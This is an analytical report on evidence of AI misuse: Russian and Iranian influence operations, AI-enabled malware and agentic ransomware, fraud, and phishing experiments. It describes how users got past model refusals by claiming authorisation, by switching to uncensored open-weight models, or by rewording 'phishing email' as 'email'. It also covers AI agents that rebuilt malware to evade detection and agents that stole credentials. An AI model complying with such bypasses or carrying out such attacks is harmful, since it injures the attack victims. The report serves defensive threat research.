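# Recorded Future's reports on AI misuse and what they show about AI risk

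## What Recorded Future has found

Recorded Future sells threat intelligence, which is information about who carries out cyberattacks, fraud and covert propaganda, what tools they use and whom they target. It had more than 1,900 clients in 75 countries, including the governments of 45 countries, when Mastercard agreed to buy it for $2.65 billion (Mastercard, 2024). Mastercard completed the purchase on 20 December 2024.

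Insikt Group, Recorded Future's research division, writes the company's public reports. Its analysts collect websites and their registration records, posts on criminal forums and Telegram channels, malware samples, network data and stolen card numbers offered for sale. They cannot see what anyone types into ChatGPT or Claude, so when they conclude that a propagandist or a thief used AI, they have either inferred it from this evidence or relied on someone else's disclosure.

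The question behind these reports is how much AI helps the people who misuse it. Researchers call this uplift, the difference between what an actor achieves with AI and what the same actor would achieve without it. AI can increase the volume, reach, speed or quality of an actor's work, and a gain in one doesn't guarantee a gain in another. For example, a propagandist may publish ten times as many articles that nobody reads, and a fraudster may write emails faster without making them more convincing. Uplift also depends on the actor's skill, since a tool that is worthless to a veteran hacker may help a beginner a great deal.

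People cite this evidence in debates about whether misuse justifies limits on releasing powerful AI models, and about how close the world is to attacks that run with no human directing them. They also cite it in debates about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. A developer's safeguards on its own service may not achieve much if criminals can switch to those models.

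### Influence operations

The company's most detailed account of AI in actual use is about CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news websites that researchers at Clemson University first identified. Recorded Future's Insikt Group described the network in *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* (May 2024). By March 2024, twelve sites posing as American, British and French outlets had published more than 19,000 articles. Most were real news stories that a language model had translated or rewritten, and new ones appeared every hour. The analysts linked the network to John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who fled to Russia in 2016.

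The evidence of AI use is unusually good here because the operators carelessly left parts of their prompts in the published text. More than 90 articles on one site contained an instruction to the model to rewrite the piece from a conservative standpoint, against the Macron government's liberal policies and in favour of working-class French people. Another leftover passage listed who should look good (Trump, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., Russia) and who should look bad (Biden, the Democrats, big pharma).

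It shows that the network used AI and what for, but not that anyone read the result. Recorded Future distinguished the AI-generated content from pieces that people had written by hand, which had begun to draw significant engagement. One of the handwritten pieces claimed that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had bought King Charles's former residence for £20 million. A social media post sharing it passed 250,000 views in a day.

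The operators registered nearly all of 120 new websites within three days of that report. Insikt Group examined the sites in Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders* (June 2024). It found over 1,000 invented journalists with AI-written profiles, and saw articles from real outlets appear on fake ones within 24 hours. But as of early June, the AI-written articles had "little to no amplification on social media". The exception was a new French-language site, which carried articles that the analysts thought people had written.

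This finding is limited because the sites were less than a month old when the analysts checked, and because it covers only sharing on social media, which is just one way to find readers. Visitor numbers would have been better evidence, but the operators had stopped using the traffic-counting software that had helped Insikt Group trace their earlier sites, so even the operators no longer had detailed figures.

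More than a year later, *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (Recorded Future, September 2025) reported that CopyCop had grown but that its methods were "broadly unchanged", with marginal improvements. Insikt Group counted at least 200 new sites which, together with 94 aimed at Germany's February election, made over 300 for the year. The network had added Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili. AI probably helped most with this, since a model can supply a language that the staff do not speak. Of 35 new sites aimed at Americans, only six had carried the network's own fabrications or come up on social media. The other 29 just republished rewritten news.

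The rewritten news is meant to make a site look like a working newspaper by the time a fabricated story appears on it. If that works, the AI-written text indirectly helps the fabricated stories reach more people, but Insikt Group has not measured by how much. Recorded Future rated the network's impact as significant because its targeted stories, promoted by friendly influencers, regularly draw large audiences. Some of these stories use deepfakes, which are AI-generated or altered video and audio of people. One likely deepfake from April 2025 showed a supposed 16-year-old accusing Armenia's prime minister of sexual abuse. Mass-produced AI articles found hardly any audience in 2024, but this does not show that AI propaganda fails in general, because AI video's contribution to the stories that did spread is unknown.

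CopyCop is also a real case for the argument about open-weight models. In 2024 the leftover text had pointed to OpenAI's models. By 2025 Recorded Future thought it very likely that the operators were running their own, and named two candidates: dolphin-2.9-llama3-8b and Llama-3-8B-Lexi-Uncensored, both versions of Meta's Llama 3 that someone had altered to stop them refusing requests. The evidence for self-hosting is fairly strong:

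- Dougan had complained in public about the Western bias of AI models, and had mentioned an uncensored Llama.
- A television interview showed a script on his screen that called Ollama, a program for running models locally.
- The Washington Post and the US Treasury had separately reported that Russian military intelligence was paying for his AI servers.

The evidence for those two models in particular is weaker, though they are a reasonable guess. A leftover sentence in one article gave the model's knowledge cutoff as January 2023. The nearest match the analysts found was a Llama model with a cutoff of March 2023, and they then picked its two most popular uncensored versions.

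Either way, the network had no account that an AI company could close. Its choice of model seems to have lowered the quality of its articles. Stripping out a model's refusals can damage its ability to follow instructions, and Recorded Future found published articles containing the model's requests for clarification instead of the neatly formatted text it was told to return. Both candidate models are small and date from 2024, so removing refusals may well do less damage now.

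### Malware

In March 2024, Recorded Future's staff tested four malicious uses of AI. Those tests are now dated, and they showed what was possible rather than what attackers were doing. To describe what attackers actually do, the company later devised a five-level scale called the AI Malware Maturity Model (AIM3), which it set out in *AI Malware*. The scale covers malicious or offensive software that depends on generative AI, either during development or while it runs.

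| Level | What the attacker does with AI | An example and its rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Experimenting | Builds prototypes and demonstrations | PromptLock, ransomware that turned out to belong to an academic paper |
| 2. Adopting | Gets help with familiar chores such as phishing emails, research on targets and code | OSSTUN, software for controlling hacked machines, which the state-sponsored group RedGolf developed with Google's Gemini |
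| 3. Optimizing | Makes a model part of the attack itself | Lamehug, a data-stealing program linked to the Russian group APT28, which asks an online model for commands to explore the victim's computer |
| 4. Transforming | Has AI agents plan and carry out many steps, with a human in the loop | The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, a rating the company calls contested |
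| 5. Scaling | Runs whole campaigns with no human oversight | None |

Recorded Future also found no confirmed case of malware that includes its own model and runs it on the victim's machine. Malware such as Lamehug calls a model over the internet, so defenders can watch for the connection and block it.

These levels measure how deeply AI is built into an attack, not how dangerous the attack is or how much uplift the AI provides. HexStrike-AI, an open-source kit for security testers, is at level 3 because it uses AI agents to drive ordinary hacking tools, whether or not anyone has been attacked with it. A tampered version of an Amazon coding assistant is at level 2, even though errors in its code kept the malicious instructions from running properly. A gang that used a chatbot only to write better phishing emails would also be at level 2, even if it made a lot of money. AIM3 is therefore useful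 in the argument about autonomous attacks, which is about how much the AI does by itself.

In Recorded Future's *2026 State of Security* (2026), published in February, the company's security chief, Levi Gundert, wrote that 2025 was "not a breakout year for AI-driven cyber operations". The vast majority of known examples fell in levels 1 to 3. Criminals had released three new AI models for hacking (Nytheon AI, Xanthorox AI and GhostGPT), but the analysts concluded that these offered nothing an attacker couldn't get by jailbreaking an ordinary commercial or open-weight model. Some attempts failed. Mason (2025), in a company presentation called *AI Threat Brief*, listed one that could not effectively encrypt or wipe files, and another in which someone asked the chatbot Grok for help flooding websites with traffic and got a list of suppliers that did not exist.

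The February report mostly describes AI as making existing techniques more efficient, but it also says AI "meaningfully expands what lower-skilled threat actors can achieve". Both can be true, because AI can let less skilled attackers do more than they could before without producing techniques that the best attackers don't already use. A novice who gets a working password stealer from a chatbot has gained a great deal, even though the technique is very old. It would be useful to know how many such novices there are, but Recorded Future doesn't give a number.

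Recorded Future's *Emerging AI Threats*, an undated overview, reported that references in criminals' forum posts to guides and tools for misusing language models had fallen significantly. It attributed the drop to growing familiarity, since people stop asking how to do what they already know. That may be right, but references would also have fallen if criminals had tried the tools and lost interest, so the forum posts are inconclusive too.

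Recorded Future's next report, *H1 2026 Malware and Vulnerability Trends* (2026), published on 3 September 2026, found that attackers were experimenting with AI more openly than a year before, but that their activity from January to June was still in levels 1 to 3. The most inventive example was PromptSpy, which the security firm ESET had identified as the first known Android malware to use generative AI. Phones differ in their menus and buttons, which makes it hard to write one program that can stay installed on all of them. PromptSpy has Gemini interpret what is on the screen and return step-by-step instructions for staying on the device. This use of AI to solve a narrow problem is typical of what the analysts found.

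Recorded Future also counts the malware samples that reach its analysis service, which is firmer evidence than anecdotes. AsyncRAT, a program for controlling someone else's computer remotely, was the most common. It and four other well-known programs (Cobalt Strike, XWorm, Stealc and REMCOS) were in the top ten in the first half of both 2025 and 2026. This is decent evidence that AI-driven malware has not displaced ordinary malware, but much weaker evidence that AI made no difference, because analysts can tell from a sample which program an attacker used, but not whether a person or AI wrote the email that delivered it.

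The analysts were more worried about software flaws. They counted 215 that attackers actively exploited in the half-year, up 34% from 161 a year earlier, but did not attribute that rise to AI. They did attribute a surge in the discovery of flaws partly to AI. In one Firefox release, for example, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found, compared with 22 after tests with an earlier model. Most newly found flaws never become useful to attackers. Still, Recorded Future expects AI to help already skilled operators turn the useful ones into working attacks sooner, leaving less time to fix them.

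The report also notes that early accounts of an incident in July 2026, just after the period it covers, showed that autonomous agents could go from finding a weakness to exploiting it with limited human intervention. The "Levels 1 to 3" finding therefore applies to the first half of 2026 and may already be out of date. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), from 16 November, is subtitled "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold".

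### Fraud

On fraud the company has its largest numbers, and they reveal the least about AI.

Recorded Future's early work on voice cloning relied largely on criminals' forum posts. For *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Do Crime* (2023), Insikt Group read these threads and found the posters divided. Cloning software was cheap, rarely more than $5 a month, but it worked best in English and could not yet hold a live conversation, so a caller had to record likely answers in advance. Some sellers offered custom clones for $1,000 or more, and forums banned several of them after buyers complained about the quality. The method could work, since a journalist had used a cloned voice to get into his own bank account, but Insikt Group could not tell from the threads how often criminals succeeded.

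Recorded Future followed with a more systematic study, *Targets, Objectives, and Emerging Tactics of Political Deepfakes* (2024). Its analysts collected 82 deepfakes of politicians, journalists and other public figures from July 2023 to July 2024, and labelled each by hand. The most common purpose was promoting scams, with 22 cases (26.8%). This figure measures how people use such deepfakes. Measuring how much fraud relies on deepfakes would require a sample of frauds.

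The company does have samples of frauds. In Recorded Future's *Annual Payment Fraud Intelligence Report*, covering 2025, it counted 142 million stolen card records for sale (down 19% on the year), more than 10,500 infections of online shops with card-stealing code, and over 3,600 merchant accounts that scammers used to take payments. None of these counts separates cases that involved AI from cases that didn't. The same report nonetheless lists as a key finding that criminals "enthusiastically incorporated AI enablement into fraud attack chains". The support for that consists of:

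- one scam operation that used an AI marketing platform to write messages and choose victims
- a Telegram tutorial on building phishing pages with AI agents
- forum discussion of cloned-voice calls, AI-written call-centre scripts and fake identity documents
- an attempted fraudulent purchase from an AI service

That is enough to show that some criminals use AI and others want to. "Enthusiastically" describes the forum talk, not the amount of fraud.

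When Recorded Future does give growth rates for AI-related fraud, they seem to come from other sources. In February 2026 it reported that fraud with synthetic identity documents rose 300% in the first quarter of 2025, and that deepfake-enabled fraud had grown more than tenfold since the start of 2024. The accompanying link leads to a press release from Sumsub, which sells identity checks, and the release's headline gives the 300% figure for the United States alone. Neither growth rate comes with a starting number, so both kinds of fraud could still be rare.

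The same report describes scam compounds in Cambodia and Myanmar, which are part of a cryptocurrency scam industry that took in nearly $10 billion in 2024. The compounds' operators use AI for automation and impersonation, but they still use large numbers of coerced workers. This suggests that AI had not replaced those workers as of 2025, though it may have let each of them handle more victims.

For *Purchase Scams* (2026), a report on fake online shops, Recorded Future tracked 2,500 scam websites and 1,800 merchant accounts in the first half of 2026. The summary lists AI as one of three things accelerating these scams, along with changing shopping habits and card issuers' progress against unauthorised payments, but doesn't specify how much each contributes. The card issuers' progress could explain much of the acceleration without any AI. Recorded Future had argued in its annual report that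 better checks make stolen cards harder to use, so criminals set up fake shops and get cardholders to approve the payments themselves.

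## What AI developers and platforms see on their own services

When someone misuses a model on its developer's own service, the developer can see the account, the prompts, the answers and the refusals, while Recorded Future has to infer what happened. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that a ChatGPT user associated with Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, and that ChatGPT refused. Outside analysts could not have known about that request. CyberScoop reported that the user had also uploaded status reports, from which OpenAI learned of a much larger operation with hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts.

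That operation also used Chinese AI models running locally, which OpenAI can't see. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) acknowledges that attackers may use different models at different points in their work. A provider can't see what attackers do after they move to a rival service, or to an open-weight model on their own machines as CopyCop did. It often doesn't learn what happened to the victims either, since someone who has a chatbot write a phishing email will send it from somewhere else. Providers see more when attackers use AI agents, because an agent that carries out a break-in leaves its commands in the provider's records.

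### Influence operations

On 8 October 2026 OpenAI published *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, about a Russian and an Iranian operation. OpenAI rates such operations from 1 to 6 by how far they spread, and few had scored above 1 or 2, as Johnson reported in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026). OpenAI gave the Russian operation a 5 and the Iranian one a 4.

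The Russians targeted Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. According to their own internal reports, they posed as a Peruvian education authority and got schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) describes how a Peruvian outlet reported that one school had held such an event, a Polish news site picked up the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning the entry of people who professed support for Bandera.

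The fake email spread widely, but that is weak evidence of uplift. The Russian operators mostly used ChatGPT to write to their superiors about their work, and only in a minority of cases to generate fake material. The rating of 5 measures how far the operation spread, whether or not AI helped. The operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with, so OpenAI warned that their claims of impact "cannot be taken at face value".

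AI contributed to some of the fakes that officials noticed. The operators used ChatGPT for forged "leaked" documents and scripts for audio recordings, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026), an article on Recorded Future's news site. In one recording, a supposed employee of Bolivia's state water company claimed that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz, and the government denied it. Still, propagandists could write a script like that without AI.

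The Iranian operation is stronger evidence that AI made a difference. Its operators invented seven journalists, used ChatGPT to polish long articles and pitches to editors, and placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that Iranian operators would have found it much harder, a few years earlier, to produce text good enough for legitimate outlets. This is an expert's judgement, not a measurement, but it is plausible because the articles had to get past at least some real editors.

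The same operators also generated batches of social media comments, which attracted few likes, views or replies. OpenAI rated the articles 4 and the comments 2, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The same people used the same service to generate both, so the difference probably came from where the text appeared. Even in outlets with large audiences, though, the articles often drew little visible reaction.

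Other companies have better evidence of how common AI has become in propaganda. Meta still publishes its threat reports, now twice a year. It identified generative AI in every covert influence network disclosed in its *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), which was published in August and mostly covers the first half of the year. Some networks used AI only for profile photos, while others used it to automate text, images and video. One commercial operation in Israel had AI write relevant comments under its own posts to make them look popular. About 248,000 accounts followed the operation on Instagram, but it isn't clear how many did so because of the comments. Meta still found these networks by their behaviour and technical traces, which better writing does little to hide.

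Microsoft's 2025 Digital Defense Report identified more than 200 samples of AI-made content from foreign adversaries in July 2025, more than double the number a year earlier. Without knowing how much propaganda Microsoft examined in total, we can't tell whether AI's share grew, and some of the increase may come from better detection. A video that nobody watched also counts the same as one that millions watched. The count is far from complete, since CopyCop (which Microsoft calls Storm-1516) alone had published thousands of AI-written articles.

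### Autonomous attacks

Google claimed in November 2026 that agentic activity, in which attackers hand over a series of steps to AI agents, had crossed a "significant threshold." It said attackers were moving beyond basic prompting to autonomous multi-agent frameworks, which are programs that divide an attack among several AI agents.

Google's September report describes one of the clearest cases. According to CyberInsider, a financially motivated attacker took over an organisation's cloud infrastructure, then used a coding chatbot, a prompt and ready-made instructions for agents to plan, build and carry out a mass theft of login details in less than six hours. Besides Gemini's own logs, Google draws on its tracking of known groups and on investigations by Mandiant, its subsidiary that helps hacked organisations.

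The case is good evidence that criminals can run a campaign this way, but it doesn't show how many do. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, went further in ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, saying that their operations had benefited too. He presented this as an assumption, and even if it is right, it doesn't show how much they benefited. Microsoft's 2026 Digital Defense Report, summarised in a company "CISO Cheat Sheet" on 3 November, records real autonomous attacks from July 2026 onwards but says that their volume remains low. That is compatible with Google's claim, since a new kind of attack can exist and still be rare.

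The best-known example is JADEPUFFER, a ransomware operation that the cloud security firm Sysdig disclosed on 1 July 2026. Sysdig considers it the first documented case of ransomware driven by an AI agent. The attack began with a known flaw in Langflow, an open-source tool for building AI applications. According to ThaiCERT's *JADEPUFFER Operation Found Using an LLM Agent to Conduct Automated Ransomware Attacks* (2026), the agent explored the victim's systems, stole credentials, moved to other machines, and encrypted and destroyed data. It retried steps that failed.

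It's less clear how much a person did. ThaiCERT counts the initial break-in among the automated stages, whereas Mishcon de Reya's *JADEPUFFER* (2026) describes the agent as autonomous "after initial deployment". Scholes (2026), in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*, cites an analyst at the security firm Expel who pointed out that a human operator, apparently an unskilled one, still directed the model. The attacker had given no bitcoin address, so victims could not have paid, and had stored no decryption keys to restore their files. So the agent could do a lot of damage, but the operation was a poor way to make money.

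The security firm ZeroFox considered the results of such agents unreliable and had not yet seen anyone selling packaged toolkits for agentic attacks, which might help explain the low volume. However, attackers can also download free frameworks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) names one, PentAGI, that automates each stage of an attack for anyone who installs it.

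Anthropic's report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In it, Anthropic tries to estimate uplift by looking at how AI changed the speed, scale and depth of each attacker's work. The company investigated suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for stealing data and demanding payment not to leak it. In one case, the attackers went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud environment in roughly three hours. In another, they extracted more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

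Some operations were also large. One affiliate downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched their code for passwords and keys that developers had left there. A Russian espionage operation, which Anthropic's evidence links to the group Midnight Blizzard, targeted more than 20 organisations. It had AI agents monitor whether security products detected its malware, and rebuild the malware until it was no longer detected.

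These attacks had real victims, which makes them much stronger evidence than a forum post about what AI might do. Anthropic judges that such campaigns would have required many skilled operators only a year earlier. But ShinyHunters was already known for large thefts, and only a comparison with those would show how much faster or bigger the new ones were. AI executed or orchestrated most of the cyber operations Anthropic described, but this is weak evidence about attacks in general, because Anthropic chose the most notable cases and says they "aren't typical misuse".

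Only one case of misuse involved Claude Fable or Mythos, Anthropic's strongest models. It was illicit distillation, in which someone trains another model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic says its safeguards greatly reduce Mythos's ability to perform harmful cyber tasks. The safeguards may well have helped, but attackers may also have got what they needed from weaker models, or some misuse may have escaped detection. The harm that Anthropic documents came from its less powerful models, so it doesn't show what attackers could do with the strongest ones.

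### Skill and safeguards

Companies disagree about which attackers benefit most from AI. A section of Anthropic's report is titled "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers", and CyberScoop summarised the finding as AI having removed state hackers' skill advantage over lone criminals.

Meta analysed about a month of Meta AI assistant prompts that its classifier had flagged as risky. Nearly 92% involved developing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), 1.3% concerned ransomware, and about 1% concerned ways to avoid detection. Meta concluded that most of these users were at an early stage and that AI was letting less skilled people attempt attacks.

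The percentages partly reflect what the classifier can recognise. A request for ransomware is easy to flag, but a request for a polite email from a bank may look like ordinary office work. The low figure for phishing and other deception (under 5% for each technique) therefore isn't good evidence that attackers rarely want it. The percentages also count attempts, whether or not they succeeded. When Meta examined particular users who had persistently tried to get round its safeguards, it found that several could not manage basic tasks such as gaining full control of an Android phone.

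The most direct evidence on how skill affects what attackers make with AI comes from Talos, the threat research group of the network company Cisco. Programs such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini leave logs of their users' prompts on the machines they run on, and Talos collected these logs from attackers' computers. Biasini (2026) reports in *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!* that novices could make malicious software that technically worked, but it had limited functions and they struggled to improve it. Experts used the same kind of models to make sophisticated, complex tools.

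Anthropic and Talos disagree partly because they compare different things. Anthropic compares what one person can do now with what it took a team to do before, while Talos compares beginners with experts when both have AI. AI could help both groups and still leave a wide gap between them. But if Talos is right, it's an exaggeration to say that skilled attackers have lost their advantage. Talos's logs are better suited to this question because they include unimpressive attackers as well as notable ones, though they come only from people careless enough to leave them where Talos could get them.

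The logs also give reason to doubt safeguards. Users seldom needed an elaborate trick and often just told the model "I'm allowed to do this". One user gave up on a model that refused and switched to an uncensored version, which complied. In another case, a model objected to helping someone who ran denial-of-service attacks, which flood a site with traffic, but only after the tools were ready. Biasini found the same weakness across providers.

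Providers can't treat a refusal as a prevented attack. For the user who switched models, the first provider's records would show a refusal, and only the log on the user's machine shows that the work got done. Refusals may still prevent some attacks, since people they discouraged may never have become attackers, in which case their logs would not be in the collection.

### How the findings compare with Recorded Future's

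The sources largely agree about propaganda. OpenAI found a gap between the Iranian operation's comments and its articles that resembles the one between CopyCop's mass-produced articles and its targeted stories. Bot Mutiny adds that OpenAI has exposed 30 influence operations in two and a half years, and that those that got into real media outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts. Meta's finding that every network used AI is consistent with this, because it concerns adoption rather than impact.

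On hacking the companies seem further apart, partly because their evidence covers different periods.

| Source | Main evidence | Period | Finding on autonomous attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded Future | Malware samples, criminal forums, public disclosures | January to June 2026 | AI-enabled malware stayed in levels 1 to 3 of AIM3 |
| Meta | Its own platforms and AI assistant | Mostly the first half of 2026 | Attackers do not yet use agents extensively at scale |
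| Anthropic | Activity on Claude | December 2025 to August 2026 | Most of its selected cyber cases involved AI executing or orchestrating attacks |
| Google | Hacked organisations, tracked groups, its own platforms | Reports of September and November 2026 | Agentic activity has crossed a significant threshold |
| Microsoft | Its security products and services | Report of autumn 2026 | Real attacks from July, but at low volume |

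Agentic attacks may have increased somewhat in July, after Recorded Future's period ended, but the dates of disclosure make the change look larger than it was. The six-hour campaign in Google's September report took place in the second quarter, according to CyberInsider, and it looks like level 4 by AIM3's definitions. Google published it on 8 September, five days after Recorded Future's report came out. JADEPUFFER must also have been under way by the time Sysdig disclosed it on 1 July. Recorded Future's finding was reasonable given what was public, but it understates what attackers were doing in the first half of the year.

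The companies are also counting different things. Recorded Future's AIM3 ratings and sample counts are mainly about malicious software, but the ShinyHunters affiliates relied heavily on stolen keys and login tokens. An agent that logs in with a stolen token and copies a database may leave no malware to collect. ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, has a similar gap. In another study, Anthropic could fit all of its 13,873 observations of malicious activity into ATT&CK, but it has no entry for an AI directing the whole attack by itself, so a count by technique would look much the same whether a person or an agent had done the work.

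Sometimes two companies see different parts of the same attack. The Russian operation in Anthropic's report used hotel Wi-Fi to send guests to malicious pages. Microsoft had already described that method of theft and malware delivery in July 2026, under the name CaptiveCrunch. The attackers had used Claude, so Anthropic could add how they used AI.

Meta's findings on fraud cover some of what Recorded Future's numbers leave out. Meta saw scammers use AI at every stage of a scam. One network of more than 500,000 accounts and Pages posted AI-generated images to find victims for gift-card fraud. But Meta found no scam that AI had automated from start to finish. The main obstacles were setting up believable businesses to take payments, moving the money and laundering it. This fits well with Recorded Future's evidence. The merchant accounts it tracked behind fake shops are one way to get past the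 first obstacle, and scam compounds still need large numbers of workers.

Neither company can say how much more money scammers make because of AI. Meta often can't see what scammers do after they move a victim to another service. Anthropic's report describes a ShinyHunters affiliate who used Claude to develop an online shop for stolen payment cards. Recorded Future could easily include those cards in its count of cards for sale without any evidence connecting them to AI.

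## Studies that measure what AI adds

To measure uplift, researchers need a no-AI baseline. Recorded Future and the AI developers usually lack one, but a few researchers have found or made one. One team compared a propaganda site before and after it adopted AI, and others compared phishing emails written by AI and by humans by sending both to people. A study of criminal forums has no baseline, but it covers enough discussions to give some idea of how common different uses of AI are.

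### Propaganda

DC Weekly was a fake American news site in the Russian network that Recorded Future calls CopyCop. Until September 2023 its operators copied stories almost word for word, mostly from the hyperpartisan Gateway Pundit and Russia's RT. On 20 September they began publishing rewritten versions, and one of that day's articles carried a leftover note crediting OpenAI's GPT-3. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compared articles from before and after that date, using 22,889 articles from April to November 2023.

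After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day. Output had slumped in the two months before, so the researchers sensibly used the busier months before that as the baseline. However, they had no similar site without AI to compare it with, and couldn't rule out other changes, such as extra staff. The size of the increase is also a little surprising, since copying and pasting is already quick. AI may have helped partly because the operators used it to choose stories as well as rewrite them. Leftover text shows that a model scored articles for importance and gave a Fox News piece about the US tax authority a 75.

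The evidence that AI widened the site's range of topics is weaker. Wack and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate what share of each article belonged to each of 28 topics, then calculated each article's entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of topic i. Entropy is zero for an article on one topic and rises as the article spreads over more topics. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, which the researchers took to mean that the site covered more topics. But this average measures how mixed the individual articles are, so a site with 28 articles, each on a different topic, would score zero.

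The change in sources is better evidence. With AI, the operators could rewrite mainstream stories from Fox News with the slant they wanted and translate Russian state media into English. The site also published more about guns and crime, even after the researchers adjusted for the wars in Ukraine and Israel. That shift may have been deliberate, or it may have resulted from using Fox News stories.

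The researchers tested persuasiveness in a survey experiment with 880 American adults, using ten articles about the war in Ukraine from before the switch and ten from after it. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with the article's main claim. The older articles did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site about equally credible in both periods. Writers at other outlets wrote the older articles, so AI roughly matched human writers.

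The operators therefore seem to have published more articles with little or no loss of persuasiveness. But the survey showed people the articles, so it couldn't measure how many would have come across them otherwise. Recorded Future found hardly anyone sharing CopyCop's AI-written articles in mid-2024. The study also doesn't measure whether the extra articles helped the site's fabricated stories spread. Tens of thousands of people on social media, including members of the US Congress, repeated one of those stories, which falsely claimed that Zelensky had bought luxury yachts.

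### Phishing

Phishing is easier to test because researchers can send the emails themselves and count the clicks. For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues recruited 101 people around universities, told them to expect targeted marketing emails, and randomly divided them into four groups. They published the results in a journal as *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (2026).

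The first group got a generic scam email, and 12% clicked the link. The second got an email written by human experts, and 54% clicked. For the third, an AI system, mostly using GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, searched the web for information about each person and wrote them a personal email, and 54% clicked. In the fourth group, a human could correct the AI's work, which made little difference (56% clicked).

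The AI-written emails got 4.5 times as many clicks as the generic email, and as many as the emails experts wrote without AI. The comparison with the generic email doesn't isolate the effect of AI, because the AI emails were personalized and the generic one was barely personalized.

Although the AI and the experts tied, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference, because each group had about 25 people and one click moves a group's rate by four percentage points. The experts also weren't doing their best work, since they wrote a single invitation to join a research project and sent it to their whole group, while the AI wrote a different email for each person.

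AI's clearest advantage was cost. The researchers did the AI's job by hand for four targets, which took about 34 minutes per target. The AI did it for about four cents. Safeguards were not much of an obstacle. Most models refused to write a "phishing email", but asking for an "email" instead was usually enough.

Heiding and colleagues also estimated that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable. This estimate is much less reliable than the click rates because they had no credible figures for how often a click leads to money. They instead borrowed rates from legitimate marketing, ranging from 0.6% to 7.9%, and assumed each success pays $136.

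Their calculation of hourly profit also counts 30 minutes of the experts' time for every recipient, even though one email served the whole group. By that calculation, with US wages and the middle conversion rate, the experts lose $31 an hour and the AI makes $66. If we spread the 30 minutes over 25 recipients, the experts make about $50 an hour. The AI's advantage would grow again in a large campaign against varied targets, where one email wouldn't suit everyone. But an attacker would first have to build the system, which the researchers priced at $16,120. They calculated that even with low wages, the attacker would need between 2,859 and 54,123 targets to break even, depending on the conversion rate.

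The headline numbers have spread more widely than these details. Microsoft reports a 54% click-through rate for AI-automated phishing, a 4.5-fold increase. According to SC Media's *Higher phishing success, profitability seen with AI emails*, the company's 2025 Digital Defense Report compares this with 12% for conventional phishing and says AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable. These figures all match those of Heiding and colleagues.

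A much larger experiment, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026), found a smaller effect. It tested 7,741 employees of a German university during the university's regular phishing training. The researchers' system searched for each person's email address, built a profile from the results and wrote an email to match. It used only models that ran on their own machines, as an attacker hiding from AI companies might. For comparison, a senior researcher wrote personal emails to 100 people, spending seven minutes on each.

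| Study | Generic email | AI-personalised email | Email by human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues, 101 people | 12% | 54% | 54% (one email for the whole group) |
| Czybik and colleagues, 7,741 people | 4.1% (human-written), 3.7% (AI-written) | 10.0% | 24.2% (a separate email for each person) |

In this study, AI added nothing to generic phishing, and its personalized emails did less than half as well as the human's, but they were far cheaper. At these rates, the human needed about 29 minutes of skilled work per click, while the AI system cost about 30 cents per click.

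Czybik and colleagues conclude that AI personalisation nearly triples the click rate, but this is probably too high. Everyone who got a personal email had information about them online, while most people who got a generic one did not, and these two kinds of people may behave differently. The researchers also sent generic emails to 600 people who did have information online. Their click rates ranged from 3.3% to 7.6% across six small groups and averaged about 6%. Compared with that average, personalisation didn't quite double the rate. The topics differed too. The human-written generic email was about resetting a password, whereas the personal ones were often about conferences or collaborations, which academics may find more interesting.

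More information about the recipients didn't make the AI's emails more effective either. People with the longest profiles clicked on 6.3% of its personalized emails, compared with more than 12% for everyone else. The researchers found that when the model had a lot of information, it tended to paraphrase and move away from the details that made an email personal.

Stronger models would probably do better than the small ones Czybik and colleagues used, which had at most 14 billion parameters. In a small trial, ChatGPT produced better profiles. The university had also warned its staff that a phishing exercise was coming, which probably lowered all the click rates. On the other hand, the researchers had the spam filter let their emails through, though this may not have mattered much, since the university's filters flagged only one email when tested on 3,949 of them.

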